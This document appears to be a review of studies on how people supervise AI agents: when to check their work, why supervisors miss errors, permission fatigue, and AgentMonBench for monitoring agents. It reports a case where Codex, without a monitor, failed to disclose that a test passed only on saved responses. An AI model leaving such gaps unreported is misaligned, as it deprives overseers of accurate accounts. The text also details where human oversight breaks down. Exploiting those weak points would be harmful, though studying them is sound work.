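Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked hotels, edited images and did other everyday jobs. People mostly went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirmation:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it looks wrong, go back and inspect the steps in order until the first error.
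3. **Correction:** tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redoing:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

Their model adds up the time for these activities and places the checks so that the expected total is as small as possible. It needs to know how likely each step is to succeed and how long it takes to confirm a result, inspect a step, correct it and redo it. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i and will next look after step j. The expected time from there to the end is:

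T(i, j) = C + P(no error)·V(j) + Σ P(first error in step m)·[D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j. D is the time to inspect every step from i + 1 to m, K is the time to correct step m, and R is the time to redo steps m to j. V(x) is the expected time for everything after step x if the remaining checks are in the best places. A program calculates V backwards from the last step and picks the j with the smallest T at each point.

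Suppose one agent builds the refund feature in four steps of ten minutes, each with a 90% chance of success. The owner needs two minutes to confirm a result and one minute to inspect a step during diagnosis. The table shows the expected minutes beyond the first 40 minutes of work. It leaves out the time for corrections, which is the same under every schedule.

| When the owner checks | Confirming | Diagnosis | Redoing | Total |
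|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 2.9 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| After every step | 8.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 13.8 |

Each step fails 0.11 times on average (0.1/0.9), since a corrected step can fail again. With a single check at the end, a failure in step 1 means redoing four steps, a failure in step 2 means redoing three, and so on. At 10 minutes per step, the average rework is 0.1/0.9 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 10 = 11.1 minutes. Adding a check after step 2 reduces the sum in brackets from 10 to 6, and the average rework to 6.7 minutes.

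The best schedule depends on how long a confirmation takes and how reliably the agent completes each step. The owner should check after every step if a confirmation takes less than about 1.2 minutes, and only at the end if it takes more than about 4.8 minutes. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing job, the model placed a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time. When a few steps were more error-prone than the rest, it placed more checks among them.

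The model counts only minutes, so a wrong payment to a customer would count the same as a misplaced button. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include consequences besides time, and could require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent is.

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in three tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They planted errors that real agents had made. Each person did every task twice with different content, once checking only at the end and once checking at the points set by the model.

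With the model's checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.54% less, and 39 people (81%) preferred working this way. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to think about the latest steps.

Almost all of the time saved was on tasks with an early error, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with an error in the middle took about 2% less, and those with a late error took 4.5% more. This favours checking a coding job soon after the first code exists.

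The experiment compared the model's schedule with only one alternative, a check at the end. In separate simulations, the schedule was also slightly faster than the best of many schedules with randomly placed checks. But the tasks were short, each planted error had a clear right answer, and the agents worked alone.

### Changing later steps after seeing a result

After a check, a person may want to change what the agent does next. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a scientist and an agent write and carry out a plan together inside a document. The scientist can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run one step, read the result, edit the later steps and resume. For example, someone reviewing the literature can read the first search results before deciding whether to search more widely or follow up one topic.

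Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat assistant in a lab study with 16 people, who found that Cocoa was easy to use and gave them control over the agent. In a week-long field study, seven researchers added their expert knowledge through the steps they had assigned to themselves. Participants also said that they could catch errors early and change direction without starting again. These are impressions, and they come from scientists rather than programmers, so they're weak evidence about how many errors such a tool prevents in code.

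In the refund example, the owner could let agent A finish the database code, see that it stores amounts in cents, and add this to the plan before B and C start. This is slower than starting all three at once, and it works only if the owner notices that the unit matters.

### What people find in a log of an agent's actions

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a person who checks a faulty result notices the fault. But the eight people they watched failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though these people knew they were there to check.

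*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this problem, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of the agent's actions with screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer despite the supervision. When the task was to order a pizza, only one of nine results was wrong. In that case, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

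Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of what the agent had done. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A coordinator's report that it had explored the code, divided the work and run the tests could reassure the shop owner in the same way.

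The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A clearer display evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement, though the figures are rough because the study had only 12 people, and the tasks were questions with answers on the web.

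### Passing tests and confident programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with defects in an agent's Python functions, the 36 participants fixed only 39% (28 of 71) of the defects that the displayed tests did not reveal. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply accepted the code. The table shows how far they got with the 71 defects.

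| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The biggest loss is between the first two rows, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

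One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Someone has to think of refunds as a risk before they can write that test.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference is the time needed for the repair. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often gave work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

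After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong. Participants fixed 51% of the defects in the next three tasks, up from 28%. More of their checks exposed the defect, and they more often understood what they saw, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the interface may explain part of the improvement.

The 39% success rate would change the schedule for the four-step refund job. The check after step 2 takes two minutes and saves an average of 4.8 minutes of diagnosis and redoing. If the owner noticed only 39% of the errors at that point and all of them at the end, the check would save about 1.9 minutes, less than the time it takes. An owner who missed an error would also start the later search in the wrong place, at step 3, because they would trust steps 1 and 2.

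It may therefore be better to improve the check than to add another one. Halfway through the refund job, the owner could ask for the $12.50 test refund and look at the database entry. If the entry is 12, the owner can see the mistake without reading the code.

### Ten workers and one person

The model covers a single agent that completes its steps in order. Suppose instead that ten agents work at once and each needs a two-minute check after every 20 minutes of work. The owner would spend 20 of every 22 minutes on checks alone. If each check covers two steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the owner would find errors in about two of the ten checks, and diagnosing and correcting them would take longer than the two minutes left.

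The workers would have to wait as well. If all ten start together, they reach their first check together, and the last one waits 18 minutes for its turn. If the owner lets them continue in the meantime, an error in A's code can spread to B and C before anyone looks at it. The work to be redone then includes the other workers' code, which the model leaves out.

Giving the owner a few checks that cover the whole team would probably be better. The coordinator could collect the workers' open questions and send them as one list. The owner could check the agreed interfaces before the work is divided, then test the merged program. This suggestion is based on the costs above, not on an experiment with ten workers.

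Permission requests suggest what happens when one person gets many interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who develop software with agents and a survey of 115 more. One interviewee said that approving something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said they could not see what the worker agents were doing when several ran at once.

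Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they say.

More than three quarters of the respondents checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it wouldn't catch the refund error, because B's call to A's save function is an ordinary edit to an expected file.

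Setting rules in advance may not solve the problem of too many requests. In an experiment by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote beforehand blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action or having a model review it. Users had set most of the rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the work. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

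### Why reliable agents are hard to supervise

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. The operator still has to step in when something goes wrong, but is now badly prepared to do so.

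Later research called this the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who used to do the job now watches a display, and has to work out what is happening again before taking over. An operator who has found nothing wrong a hundred times will also look less closely the next time, because checking seems pointless. That may be reasonable each time, but the operator may still miss the one failure that matters.

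*Looks Fine to Me* gives a small hint of how quickly this can happen. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. A programmer who no longer writes payment code will gradually forget what can go wrong in it. Their position paper draws on research from many fields, and some of its evidence about current AI tools comes from early studies and people's own accounts. The effect on people who supervise coding agents for years is unknown.

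This conflicts with the scheduling model, in which the best number of checks falls as agents improve. For a job with 16 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the model's best schedule has one check, at the end. About 15% of such jobs contain an error (1 − 0.99^16), so the person checking would find nothing wrong in roughly six jobs out of seven, which is the kind of experience that makes people careless. A schedule chosen to minimise time, on the assumption that the person is always alert, may therefore have too few checks.

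### Tools that bring hidden decisions to the person

If people can't watch everything, a tool could select what they need to see. This differs from having another agent review the code for bugs, because the tool looks for decisions that belong to the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a set of tests called AgentMonBench to measure how well language models can do this. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

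- **Unstated rules:** The researchers deleted a few requirements from a project's description. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify, such as the unit of a refund.
- **Changed behaviour:** They made five changes to a program that contradict its description but pass the existing tests. The model has to find them.
- **Decisions that users objected to:** They took real programming sessions and cut each one off before the user complained. The model has to identify the decision that led to the complaint, for example to delete saved data during a cleanup.

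Sun and colleagues also built a tool that sorts the evidence before the model reads it. For a session, it groups the user's requests, the agent's actions and the agent's replies. For a program, it links related pieces of code and matches them with the description. The table covers five of the eight models, and each cell gives the score from 0 to 1 with the original material and then with the tool.

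| Model | Unstated rules | Changed behaviour | Decisions that users objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.49, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.44, 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46, 0.51 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.28 |

The tool usually helped, but even the best models missed a lot. Two other language models assigned these scores, so small differences mean little. A stricter measure for the real sessions was how often a model pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence, and the best result was 61%.

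Long records made the task harder. Sun and colleagues compared results by record length for three models. Without the tool, the models' average on this stricter measure fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. The tool raised the average on the longest third by about 11 points. A team of ten workers produces a very long record, so a monitor would probably do worst on large teams, where the owner most needs it.

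The test's instructions also gave the models information they wouldn't have at work: every session contained a decision worth raising, and every altered program contained exactly five changes. A monitor for the refund job would have no assurance that there was anything to find. If it raised too many harmless decisions, the owner would soon treat its messages like any other permission request.

Sun and colleagues also connected their tool to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more, so Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. In another, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed using only saved responses, and Codex reported that nobody had tested the live connection. Without the tool, Codex disclosed neither problem. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work,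 but they include both a gap in the plan and a misleading result that appeared only during the work.

AgentMonBench tests whether models find the right decisions, but it doesn't test whether people then make better ones. Grunde-McLaughcolin and colleagues' last study gives reason to doubt that they do, because listing an agent's assumptions made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. How the tool presents a decision may matter a great deal. For example, "Agent B passes amounts in dollars" helps only an owner who knows what A's function expects, while any shop owner would see the problem in "The customer received $12.50, but the page shows $0.12".
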